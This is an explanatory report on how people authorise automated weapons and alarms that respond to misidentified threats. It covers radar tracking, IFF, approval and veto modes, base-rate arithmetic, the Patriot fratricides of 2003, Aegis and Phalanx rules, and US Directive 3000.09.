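# Human authorisation of automated responses to misidentified threats

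## The steps from detection to force, and where a person decides

Air defences, counter-drone weapons, alarm systems and antivirus software all respond to apparent threats, many of them before anyone has looked at the object that triggered the response. They do so under pre-authorisation, which is permission a person gives in advance to respond to any object that meets stated criteria. Human authorisation in the narrower sense covers the points at which someone must approve the response or can still stop it. Those points matter most when a harmless object meets the criteria, because the person may notice the error but may also approve the response without noticing it.

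### An unidentified track

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an object 40 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 250 metres a second. It will arrive in 160 seconds. If the ship's missiles cannot hit anything closer than 10 kilometres, the crew has 120 seconds to fire. A fighter, several kinds of anti-ship missile and an airliner can all fly at that speed.

In the first step, detection, the radar registers an echo and software judges whether it stands out enough from waves, birds and weather. A person at a console usually sees only what passes that filter. The filter can drop a real object or pass an echo with no threat behind it, and an enemy may want either result. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes the US directive on autonomous weapons, which lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure. The equipment can also mislead its crew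 without enemy interference. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation on the US Army's Patriot air defence missile, mentions fictitious targets that appeared on operators' screens in 1991, and adds that the simulators did not train crews for them.

In the US doctrine for countering air and missile threats, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a track as a digital representation of an object, and say that a machine process or an operator must evaluate detections before they become a track. On the ship, software links successive radar echoes, opens a numbered record for the object, and updates the object's position, speed and height. The crew sees a moving symbol. When two aircraft cross, the software may swap their numbers and attach the history of one to the other.

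People often confuse the next two judgements, classification and identification. Classification is the judgement of what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft, missile or drone. Identification is the judgement of whose it is and whether it is hostile, friendly, neutral or unknown. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that many of the small drones friendly forces fly look similar or identical to the enemy's, so a crew can classify one correctly and still misidentify it. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) separates the same questions into three levels: friend, foe or neutral first, type of platform second, and intent third. Terms vary between documents, and joint doctrine uses "classification" for the friend-or-foe label itself.

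To classify a contact, the software compares its speed, height and the character of its echo with stored profiles, and the operator may see only the resulting label. Identification draws on more kinds of evidence. What doctrine calls positive identification uses physical evidence, such as a sighting, a known point of origin, or a radio call from a verified controller that matches the radar contact. Procedural identification relies on conduct. Friendly aircraft keep to agreed corridors, heights and times, and a crew may assume that an aircraft outside them is hostile if nothing else identifies it. A friendly pilot can break those rules innocently, for example by taking a short route home in a damaged aircraft. Doctrine also lets a crew extend one aircraft's label to others flying with it, a method the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as "guilt by association".

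Most of this does not appear on the operator's screen. On the Patriot console that Bertuccelli describes, friendly tracks are green, unknown ones amber and hostile ones red, but the colour alone does not show which evidence produced it. Some systems can also assign these labels automatically, including Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider automatic labelling useful when there are many tracks, but warn that it can lead to attacks on civilians, to fratricide (a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces) or to protection for an enemy that the machine has labelled a friend.

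The decision about force comes only at this point, and US doctrine divides it. The authority to identify a track is separate from the authority to commit, which allows a unit to prepare, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept. Both are separate from the authority to engage, which allows a unit to use a weapon against the track. A senior commander may delegate the authority to commit to a local commander and keep the authority to engage. Each of these is an authorisation gate, a point at which the response cannot proceed until a person, or a rule that a person has set, allows it. The officer at the last gate may inherit a label from someone at an earlier one and may lack the evidence for it, since units on a shared data link do not all see the same identification information. The officer also risks letting a real attacker through, so when many attack at once, doctrine lets a commander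 accept weaker identification and more risk of friendly fire in order to stop them all.

During the engagement, the machine computes an intercept point, selects a launcher, loads the target data and fires. The crew sees the predicted intercept, and with some weapons it can still call the missile back. In the assessment that follows, sensors check whether the target has gone, and the crew decides whether to fire again. A vanished track looks like a success whether the target was a missile or an airliner, so the crew may learn of a mistake only from a radio call or a search party. Meanwhile, the same faulty criteria remain in force for the next aircraft.

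In Bertuccelli's rough timetable, a Patriot battery takes 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 to check and identify the track, and 20 to choose a launcher and load the missile. On the imaginary ship, these steps would take 50 to 100 of the 120 seconds. The figures come from open sources and describe a different weapon, so they give an order of magnitude at best. Still, identification is the only step with a range, and it is the obvious place for a hurried crew to save time.

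### What IFF can and cannot show

In IFF, short for identification friend or foe, the ship's interrogator transmits a coded radio signal, a transponder aboard the aircraft replies automatically, and the interrogator checks the reply and attaches the result to the track. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, but the lack of a reply is weak evidence of anything. The transponder may have failed, the pilot may have switched it off or loaded the wrong code, or the aircraft's own wing may be blocking the antenna in a turn. Civil airliners reply to air traffic control signals but have no key to the encrypted military ones, and many small drones carry no transponder. IFF can therefore identify friends, while everything else, enemy or not, stays unknown. Doctrine treats it as one method among several. After an unknown result, according to Bertuccelli, a Patriot crew can call up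 the track's flight history or ask other sources, such as a radar aircraft.

### Approval, veto and criteria set in advance

A person can enter this sequence in three ways. Under an approval arrangement, which air defence crews call semi-automatic mode, the system proposes an engagement but does not carry it out until someone approves it. Under a veto arrangement, or automatic mode, the engagement goes ahead unless someone stops it within the time available, called the veto window. In the third arrangement, a person only sets the criteria beforehand (an area, a speed, a type of target, a period of hours) and switches the system on, and nobody examines individual tracks in time to intervene. Patriot and Aegis let their crews choose between modes, so the same weapon can operate under different arrangements on the same day.

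Bertuccelli calls approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception", and notes that consent brings more human thought to each case but takes longer. Management by exception also occurs between people. In what doctrine calls decentralised control, a higher headquarters monitors its units and intervenes only by exception, partly to keep them from engaging friendly aircraft. The headquarters therefore holds a veto, but a unit that fires quickly can do so before the headquarters intervenes.

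Public discussion usually describes all this as a person being "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. States have not agreed on these as legal classes, as Outlook India (2026) notes in an explainer on armed drones, and a person's actual control depends on the design, the deployment and whether an operator can intervene in time. US defence policy did not use the phrase "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which was published before the policy's 2023 revision. The revised text, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so weapons that a person can veto are in the same class as weapons that nobody watches. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions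 Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

In a War on the Rocks commentary, an advocate of more autonomous weapons argues that "loop" language suggests a continuous human oversight that even conventional weapons lack, and prefers to stress the judgement that people exercise before they deploy a weapon. The criticism of the term is fair whether or not one wants more autonomous weapons. The official alternatives are not much more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from the United Kingdom, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO, and "meaningful human control" from a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. None of these phrases specifies how many seconds the operator gets or what the operator must be able to see.

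Two officers who must each press a button before a missile leaves the ship are both "in the loop", but one may be better able to catch a mistake. The first has 60 seconds, the full history of the track, a radio to call the aircraft and a captain who will back a refusal, and may discover that the track is an airliner. The second has five seconds, a red symbol and an order to fire on red symbols, and cannot tell whether the machine's label is wrong because there is no other evidence. Even an officer with good evidence may not use it, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit that psychologists call automation bias.

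### Weapons control status and the no-answer rule

What a crew may do about an unknown track depends heavily on a standing order, the weapons control status. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-binding advisory, names it as one of three tools with which an air defence commander manages the battle, and says that the commander can delegate the authority for it down to the tactical level. The order has three settings:

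- Weapons hold: crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- Weapons tight: crews may also fire at tracks that they have identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: crews may fire at any track that they have not identified as friendly.

The ship's track has given no IFF reply and remains unknown. The crew may fire on that evidence under weapons free but not under weapons tight, although it knows the same amount about the object under either status. The status therefore determines which errors can get a friendly aircraft shot down. A broken transponder may be enough under weapons free, whereas under weapons tight a person or system must first wrongly identify the aircraft as an enemy. US doctrine treats self-defence as inherent in every weapons control procedure, so a crew that believes the track is attacking can fire even under weapons hold. That belief may rest on the same error that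 the status was supposed to contain.

A related order says what happens when a crew or a machine asks for approval and hears nothing. This is the no-answer rule, and it separates approval from veto more sharply than any label. Under approval, silence means no. Under veto, silence means yes. An older text of the U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons contained both. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications was not to engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Yet the same text let supervised autonomous weapons choose and engage targets, though never people, in defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for individual approval. (The directive is in motion again: a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update, to which Senator Gallego (2026) responded with a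 letter of concern.)

Human units need the rule as much as machines do, but it does not always require them to hold back. In exceptional cases, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow an attacking force to strike an unexpected surface target even when it cannot coordinate the strike, provided the joint commander approves. The attacking force's commander then takes on the added risk of friendly fire.

### The same steps in a camera and a virus scanner

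Security cameras that report guns and software that quarantines files go through the same sequence as missile systems, with different responses at the end.

| Step | Warship | Camera that reports a gun | Antivirus software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A radar echo | A shape in a video frame | A new file or unusual activity |
| Tracking | A numbered track | The shape, followed from frame to frame | A record of the file and what it does |
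| Classification | Aircraft, missile or drone | Gun, phone or umbrella | Program, script or document |
| Identification | Hostile, friendly, neutral or unknown | An attacker's weapon, a guard's or a stage prop | Malicious or legitimate |
| Decision | An officer or the weapon's mode | A reviewer, or a rule that sends the alert at once | Usually a rule, sometimes an analyst |
| Response | A missile | A lockdown or a call to armed police | Isolation of the file so that it cannot run |
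| Assessment | A check that the track has gone | A search of the person or place | Deletion or restoration |

The harm a mistake can do differs greatly between the columns. An administrator can restore a quarantined file, so it often makes sense for the software to act first and a person to review the case later, although quarantining a system file can stop a computer from working in the meantime. Shooting down an airliner is irreversible. The camera falls in between, because the police can look for themselves before they use force, although they arrive expecting a gun.

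### Wrong identification and bad decisions

A bad outcome alone does not show which step failed. If the ship's track is an airliner and the crew labels it an attacking fighter, the identification is wrong, even if firing at a real attacker would have been lawful and sensible. If the crew correctly recognises an enemy patrol aircraft that is flying away and shoots it down against orders, the error is in the decision. This report is about wrong identification. The boundary is less clear when the error concerns intent, as when a crew correctly recognises a neutral state's fighter but wrongly concludes that it is attacking. That case also counts as wrong identification, because identification includes judging whether an object is hostile.

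A second officer who must approve an engagement can restrain a rash colleague without knowing more than the colleague does. But to correct a wrong identification, the second officer needs evidence that the earlier steps missed or misread, and enough time to examine it.

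## Why many alarms are wrong when threats are rare

How often an officer sees a wrong label depends on how accurate the equipment is and how many harmless objects it observes for each real threat. Even an accurate system may be wrong in a large share of its alarms if it watches a sky full of friendly aircraft, because it has so many chances to make a rare mistake. Simple probability theory lets us calculate that share, how sure a crew should be before it fires, and how many mistakes an approving officer is likely to catch.

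### Overlapping measurements and a threshold

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes decisions of this kind. For example, a radar's software might combine speed, height and echo into a single score that is higher for objects that look more like missiles. Missiles score higher on average, but a fast aircraft in a dive can outscore a slow missile. On a chart, the scores of the aircraft and of the missiles form two overlapping bell curves. The system's sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores around one peak).

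The software also needs a threshold, a score above which it labels an object a threat. Wherever the designer puts it, some aircraft will score above it (false alarms) and some missiles below it (misses). A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. Only better evidence, which moves the curves apart, can reduce both at once. The table shows the trade-off for a system with a sensitivity of 2 that observes 100 threats and 100,000 harmless objects.

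| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless score | Threats missed | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 98% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.13% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.003% | 58% |

People often confuse the figures in the last two columns. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that the system labels as threats. The other figure is the share of alarms that are wrong, which is the one that matters to an officer who has to act on an alarm. With the threshold at 3, the system mislabels only about one harmless object in 740, yet nearly nine in ten of its alarms are wrong.

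### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule connects the two figures. In words, the probability that an alarm is real equals the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms, real and false. In symbols, with T for a threat, H for a harmless object and A for an alarm:

$$P(T \mid A) = \frac{P(T)\,P(A \mid T)}{P(T)\,P(A \mid T) + P(H)\,P(A \mid H)}$$

Here P(T) is the base rate, the share of all observed objects that are threats. P(A | T) is the share of threats that set off the alarm, and P(A | H) is the false alarm rate. When threats are rare, P(T) is close to 0 and P(H) is close to 1, so even a tiny false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

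Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* gives a medical example. A test is right for 99% of both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

Axelsson then turns to software that looks for intruders in a computer network. His imaginary site logs a million records a day, and 20 of them are traces of an attack. If the software catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false. Catching fewer attacks matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, a drop in detection from 100% to 70% reduces the share of alarms that are real only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson expects the site's one security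 officer to start ignoring the alarms well before 98% of them are false. He had no experiments on intrusion software to support this, and relied on studies of operators in power stations and other plants.

The same reasoning applies when an aircraft fails to answer an IFF signal. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter in a 1993 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, points out that when the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is likely to be friendly. Silence alone is then probably not enough to justify firing. If there are 100 friendly aircraft for each enemy one, and 2% of the friendly transponders fail, two friendly aircraft will be silent for every silent enemy.

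### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 2003 war in Iraq, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. US Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft after misclassifying them as missiles. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study of how the system's designers treated its human operators, counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

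The two mistaken shootdowns were about 0.005% of the 41,000 sorties but 18% of the 11 engagements. Friendly sorties outnumbered the nine missiles by about 4,600 to 1, yet among the objects that Patriots engaged, missiles outnumbered friendly aircraft by 9 to 2. The system and its crews had therefore distinguished missiles from aircraft very well, despite the high share of engagements that were errors.

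With the same error rate and the same nine missiles, but only 900 friendly sorties, the expected number of wrong engagements would be 0.04, and about 0.5% of engagements would be wrong. A trial on that scale would probably produce no friendly shootdowns, so their absence is weak evidence that the system would be safe with many more friendly aircraft flying.

The figure of one in 20,500 is the rate of shootdowns per flight in that war, not the chance that a Patriot mislabels an aircraft it detects. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot batteries and put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Several batteries may track one aircraft many times during a single flight, and these observations are not independent, because a broken transponder would affect all of them. Other flights may never have come within a battery's reach. The figure is also based on only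 two shootdowns. Even if every flight had been an independent trial, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700.

### How sure a crew should be before it fires

An alarm that is wrong 18% of the time may still be worth acting on. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, given everything the crew knows. Let C_wrong be the cost of shooting at a harmless object and C_miss the cost of letting a threat through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_wrong, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which is the case when

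$$p > \frac{C_{wrong}}{C_{wrong} + C_{miss}}$$

If a wrong shot and a missed missile would do equal harm, the crew should fire only when the track is more likely hostile than not. Bertuccelli suggests that a wrong Patriot shot might kill fewer than ten people and a missed missile thousands. If a wrong shot would kill 10 people and a missed missile 1,000, then by the formula the crew should fire at anything with more than a 1% chance of being a missile.

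Fear of a chemical warhead lowers the threshold by raising C_miss. Suppose a conventional missile would kill 30 people and a wrong shot would kill 10, which puts the threshold at 25%. If the crew now believes that one missile in ten carries a chemical warhead that would kill 1,000, the average cost of a miss rises to 127 deaths and the threshold falls to about 7%. The crew should then fire even at tracks that are very probably friendly. If the intelligence about chemical warheads is false, the crew endangers its own side more for no benefit.

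The value of the defended object has the same effect. *Avoiding Fratricide*, another chapter of the 1993 study, compares the defence of an aircraft carrier with that of a wide area. One attacker that gets through can disable the carrier, so during hostilities the US Navy assumed that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could prove otherwise. Over a wide area, a second layer of defences may stop an attacker that gets past the first. A miss there does less harm, so crews gave unknown aircraft the benefit of the doubt. Two crews can therefore follow the formula correctly and still treat the same ambiguous track in opposite ways.

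A very strict threshold reduces false alarms but can miss nearly all real threats. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and there are 4,600 friendly flights per missile, the formula requires evidence 4,600 times more likely to come from a missile than from an aircraft. A system with a sensitivity of 2 would need a threshold more than five standard deviations above the average harmless score, and would miss over 99.9% of missiles. *Avoiding Fratricide* makes the same point with a sketched curve that is not based on measurements. As rules against friendly fire become stricter, total losses first fall and then rise, because more enemies get through.

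People also adjust their thresholds less than the formula requires. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) cites many experiments, including some on military target detection, in which people responded too weakly to changes in the base rate and in the consequences of errors. A crew trained for mass missile attacks may therefore remain too ready to fire when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

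### How many errors an approving officer removes

If an officer who approves engagements made mistakes independently of the machine, and let through 5% of its errors, approval would remove the other 95%. But the officer usually sees the machine's label first and may have little else to go on. Let *a* be the machine's error rate. Suppose the officer simply follows the machine in a fraction *r* of cases, checks the rest, and lets through a fraction *b* of the errors among those. The remaining error rate is

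$$a\,[\,r + (1 - r)\,b\,]$$

With *r* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.05, the bracket comes to 0.905, so approval removes less than 10% of the errors. More careful checking barely helps, since even a perfect checker would remove only 10%. If the officer followed the machine half as often (*r* = 0.45), approval would remove 52%. The relevant rate is how often the officer follows the machine when it is wrong. If wrong labels tend to look odd and officers look harder at odd ones, approval removes more errors than their overall rate of following the machine suggests. Experiments have measured how often people follow machines, and the results vary by task.

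Reliability analysts make a comparable correction. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park describe an established technique that adjusts the failure probability of one human action for its dependence on an earlier one. It has five levels of dependence, from zero (*r* = 0 here) to complete (*r* = 1).

Some deference to alerts is reasonable because an alert from a reliable system makes a threat more likely. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a rational person should then be readier to accept the object as a threat. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives an extreme case, in which a sensor reports that a milk container is empty and an operator can start the cleaning process. Given the costs and how much more reliable the sensor is than the operator, the operator does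 best to start cleaning at every alert, even after concluding that the container is not empty. The result is the same as if the sensor had started the cleaning itself.

Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most a person can add to a machine's sensitivity. If the machine and the person each have a sensitivity of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the machine's sensitivity is 2 and the person's is 1, together they reach only about 2.06, and a person who trusts the machine too little can make the result worse than the machine's alone. These are upper limits because the calculation assumes that the person has separate information and weighs it perfectly, whereas an officer who sees only the machine's symbol has no separate information and so adds nothing.

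In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) applied similar reasoning to a weapon that classifies targets while a person authorises or aborts each engagement. They measured the person's contribution as the share of uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's label is known. In their example, this contribution fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the person. They concluded that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

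That conclusion goes too far if it means that a small contribution has little value. In the Iraq totals, an officer who approved all nine missile engagements and refused both wrong ones would have prevented every wrong shot. Yet if each sortie and each missile counts as one object, this perfect officer would score only about 6% on Douer and Meyer's measure, because the machine's label settles almost every other case. The measure shows how often a person changes the outcome, but not how much each change is worth.

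An officer who checks engagements may also wrongly refuse to fire at a real threat. Suppose a machine proposes nine engagements of real missiles and two of friendly aircraft, and the officer stops 95% of the wrong ones. If each wrong shot would kill 10 people, checking every proposal would save 19 lives on average. If each missed missile kills 30 people, checking saves lives overall as long as the officer refuses fewer than about 7% of the engagements of real missiles. If each kills 1,000, the limit is about 0.2%, or one missile in 470. A human check is therefore hardest to justify where missed threats are deadliest, unless the officer has very good evidence.

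### How much time a check can take

Douer and Meyer note that approval and veto can be mathematically identical if one ignores time. In practice, the two procedures differ in what happens when the crew runs out of time.

An object that travels at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar at 20 kilometres will arrive in about 67 seconds. To destroy it at least 5 kilometres away, the crew has 50 seconds. An interceptor that averages 900 metres a second needs about 6 seconds to reach the meeting point, and the steps other than identification take another 40 on Bertuccelli's Patriot timetable. That leaves a person about 4 seconds to judge what the object is, less than half the timetable's minimum for that step. If the officer must first ask a headquarters that takes 10 seconds to answer, time runs out before the reply arrives.

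The calculation is rough, but it shows where a crew can gain time. Each additional kilometre of detection range adds 3.3 seconds. A drone at 50 metres a second would take 400 seconds to cover the same 20 kilometres. Crews have less time if they want to intercept further out, and the Defense Science Board reports that the coalition sought high-altitude intercepts because it was concerned about chemical warheads. Communications can also slow down when the crew needs them most. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* warned in 1993 that in a large battle, identification data sent down to missile batteries could saturate the networks and arrive late.

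A crew has more time to judge a distant object but often sees it less clearly. *Avoiding Fratricide* reports data from US tank exercises in which friendly fire was less common at shorter ranges, where crews could see better. It became common again at very short range, amid the stress of close combat. In air defence training, crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors. A gun crew that could not hit a jet until it was almost overhead had to decide at once.

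### What the models leave out

All these calculations treat error rates as fixed properties of the equipment and the crew, but an enemy can change them. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* notes that an enemy who knows which features the software uses to recognise aircraft could try to suppress or alter them. Axelsson mentions old advice to intruders to tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and less likely to react.

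The models also assume that each check adds new information. If the software has swapped the track numbers of two aircraft, every officer on the network sees the same wrong history, and even one who reads it carefully will approve the mistake. In the formula for approval, *b* is then close to 1, and a third or fourth officer with the same data will catch almost none of these mistakes. Officers also cannot allow for faults they have not been told about. Hawley found that tests had revealed problems with how Patriot classified tracks, but that operator training did not cover them.

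The base rate can also change within minutes. Missiles may arrive in salvos, so in the ten minutes after a launch warning, an unknown track is much more likely to be a missile than the whole-war average of one missile per 4,600 flights suggests. Gunners seem to adjust for this to some extent without instruction. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes training exercises in which a crew that had just come under attack was much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. That inference is sometimes sound, but the next aircraft may also be a friendly fighter returning from the same battle.

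## How authority is given in advance by weapon modes, rules and law

A gunner who has just come under attack is readier to fire by instinct. A commander can deliberately make a weapon readier to fire hours earlier, by specifying which objects it may engage, where, and in which mode. Those instructions determine which mistakes the weapon can make by itself and how long people have to notice them. Policy and law limit what a commander may delegate, usually in much looser terms.

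### Doctrine statements on an Aegis ship

On US Navy cruisers and destroyers, the Aegis system links a long-range radar to computers and several kinds of missile. Crews control its automatic functions with doctrine statements, which are if-then rules in the computer, whereas doctrine elsewhere in the armed forces is guidance for people. If a track meets every condition in a statement, the system takes the listed action, which can be an alert, an identity label, a recommendation to fire or a launch.

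The Navy does not publish the statements its ships use, but their conditions are based on what the radar and IFF can measure. A statement can limit a response to air tracks, a band of speeds or heights, a sector of range and bearing, a course that will pass close to the ship, or a particular IFF result. It can also exclude protected corridors. The crew chooses when the statement is active and how many missiles the ship may fire at a target.

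Public descriptions of Aegis list four engagement settings. In manual, an operator picks the track and orders the engagement. In semi-automatic, the system works out how to hit tracks that meet preset criteria, and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM (for Standard Missile) automates more of the preparation but still waits for a person to act. Auto-Special is the only setting in which the ship fires at any track that meets the criteria unless someone stops it.

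The captain holds the authority to activate a statement or change the setting. On watch, a tactical action officer directs the ship in combat on the captain's behalf, within the captain's written orders. A hardware switch can also block launches regardless of the software's commands, so a crew that distrusts a rule can prevent a launch without first finding the fault in the rule.

### One rule and a friendly aircraft that satisfies it

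Suppose the ship from the first example expects low-flying missiles from a coast to the east. The captain activates this invented statement in Auto-Special:

> Fire two missiles at any air track that is 10 to 25 kilometres away, on a bearing of 040 to 120 degrees, below 300 metres, flying at 200 to 400 metres a second, on a course that passes within 2 kilometres of the ship, outside the return corridor, and without a friendly IFF reply. Fire no more than four missiles in total. This order expires at 18:00.

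A friendly fighter is returning from a strike on that coast. Ground fire has destroyed its transponder and radio and punctured a fuel tank. The pilot stays low to avoid enemy radar, bypasses the corridor to save fuel, and flies straight toward the aircraft carrier behind the ship.

| Condition | The damaged fighter | What a stricter condition could let through |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 400 metres a second | 250 | Above 280: the slower anti-ship missiles |
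| Below 300 metres | 150 | Below 50: missiles that descend only at the end |
| Bearing of 040 to 120 degrees | 080 | A narrower sector: missiles that take an indirect route |
| Passes within 2 kilometres | 1 | Within 200 metres: missiles that turn late |
| Outside the return corridor | 5 kilometres south of it | A wider corridor: missiles that fly along it |
| No friendly IFF reply | None | Further proof of hostility: missiles that give none in time |

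The aircraft meets every condition, but three of them have the same cause. The ground fire disabled the transponder and caused the loss of fuel that kept the pilot out of the corridor and on a straight course. Under the rule, each counts as a separate sign of an attack.

Automatic identification can make this worse. One rule might label any silent track outside the corridor "assumed enemy", while another triggers fire only on tracks with that label. An operator then sees two rules indicating a threat, although both rest only on the track's silence and its position outside the corridor.

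The cap on missiles prevents the ship from firing at more than two objects before someone renews the authority, but it does not protect this pilot. The expiry time could. If the captain knows that the strike aircraft are due back at 17:30, the statement can expire at 17:15, or the crew can switch to semi-automatic until the aircraft have landed. Both precautions depend on someone giving the ship the flight schedule and updating it when the strike runs late.

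The fighter appears on radar at 40 kilometres and reaches the 25-kilometre boundary 60 seconds later. In Auto-Special mode, a launch can follow within seconds, so the crew's best chance to intervene is the minute before the rule applies, when the system may not yet have drawn their attention to the track. In semi-automatic mode, the fighter takes another 60 seconds to reach 10 kilometres. An interceptor that averages 900 metres a second needs 11 of those seconds to meet it there, which leaves an operator up to 49 seconds to decide. That time is useful only if the operator can find information the rule does not use, such as a track history that leads back to the area of the strike.

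### Phalanx, where the decision comes before the target

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre shipboard gun for shooting down missiles that have got past all the other defences. It has its own search and tracking radars. In automatic mode it can detect an object, assess whether it is a threat, fire, and check the result without an order from the ship's main combat system. It is effective only over the last one or two kilometres. A missile covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds at 300 metres a second, and in about two seconds at 700 metres a second.

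No one can investigate a track in that time. In practice, the crew decides only whether to put the gun in automatic mode, and does so before there is a target to examine. The gun's computer then filters objects by their motion, rejecting those that are moving away, are outside set speed limits, or could not hit the ship from their present course. The gun does not check IFF itself, so it can fire on a friendly aircraft whose course and speed meet these criteria unless the crew has taken the gun out of automatic mode.

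In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack in the Gulf, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff, and some of its rounds hit the battleship. The chaff met the gun's criteria for a threat, which did not cover what lay behind the target.

A human order to fire also does not guarantee that a weapon will hit the right target. In a 1996 exercise, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri used its Phalanx against a target that a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft was towing. The gun shot down the aircraft instead, and both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was clear of its engagement zone. The officer knew that the aircraft was friendly, but the gun could not distinguish friendly aircraft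 from hostile ones.

Phalanx also has a manual mode, in which it tracks an object but a person fires. Later versions carry an infrared camera that lets the operator see a small boat or a slow aircraft. The image is independent evidence of what the object is, but is of little use against a missile two seconds away.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

Both weapons fit within US policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or "judgment", and does not require a person to approve each engagement. A captain who studies the local air traffic, writes a narrow statement and activates it for an hour could plausibly satisfy the directive.

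Human approval under the directive can also involve little independent judgement. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The machine may still find, track, identify and prioritise potential targets, and choose when to fire. The weapon therefore remains semi-autonomous even if the operator simply selects whatever the software has marked as hostile, without separate evidence of what the object is.

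The rules require operator displays to be understandable to trained operators, report the system's status, and make clear how to switch functions on and off. A more general clause calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit. But no rule requires the designer to show, at the moment of decision, why the software labelled a particular track hostile.

The testing requirements are more specific. Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts, and after a software change the developers must check that critical safety features still work. Programmes must also watch for changes in the operating environment that require more tests. That clause could matter in air defence, because a trial with a few hundred friendly flights is weak evidence of how a system will perform in a war with 41,000. The directive sets no maximum error rate. Instead, a senior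 official oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and designers are asked to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives.

New autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. A modified weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets differ substantially from what the officials approved. Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

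- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against urgent or mass attacks, provided they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

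Automatic missile defence on a crewed ship appears to belong to the second group. The exemption depends on intended use, which is difficult to apply in the case of the damaged fighter because the captain intends to hit missiles, but the rule also fits an aircraft with a pilot in it. Supervision is loosely defined too. An operator must be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive sets no minimum number of seconds for this. The department can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive does not cover mines or autonomous cyber capabilities.

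The 2023 text no longer has the older directive's separate rule for lost communications, though it lists degraded communications as a possible cause of failure. Under a more general rule, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intended must end the engagement or obtain further operator input. If the link is down, it can only end the engagement. But losing the link does not itself trigger the rule, so an autonomous weapon still inside its area and time limits could carry on. A semi-autonomous weapon could finish attacking a target its operator had already chosen, but if it picked a new target by itself, it would no longer meet the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

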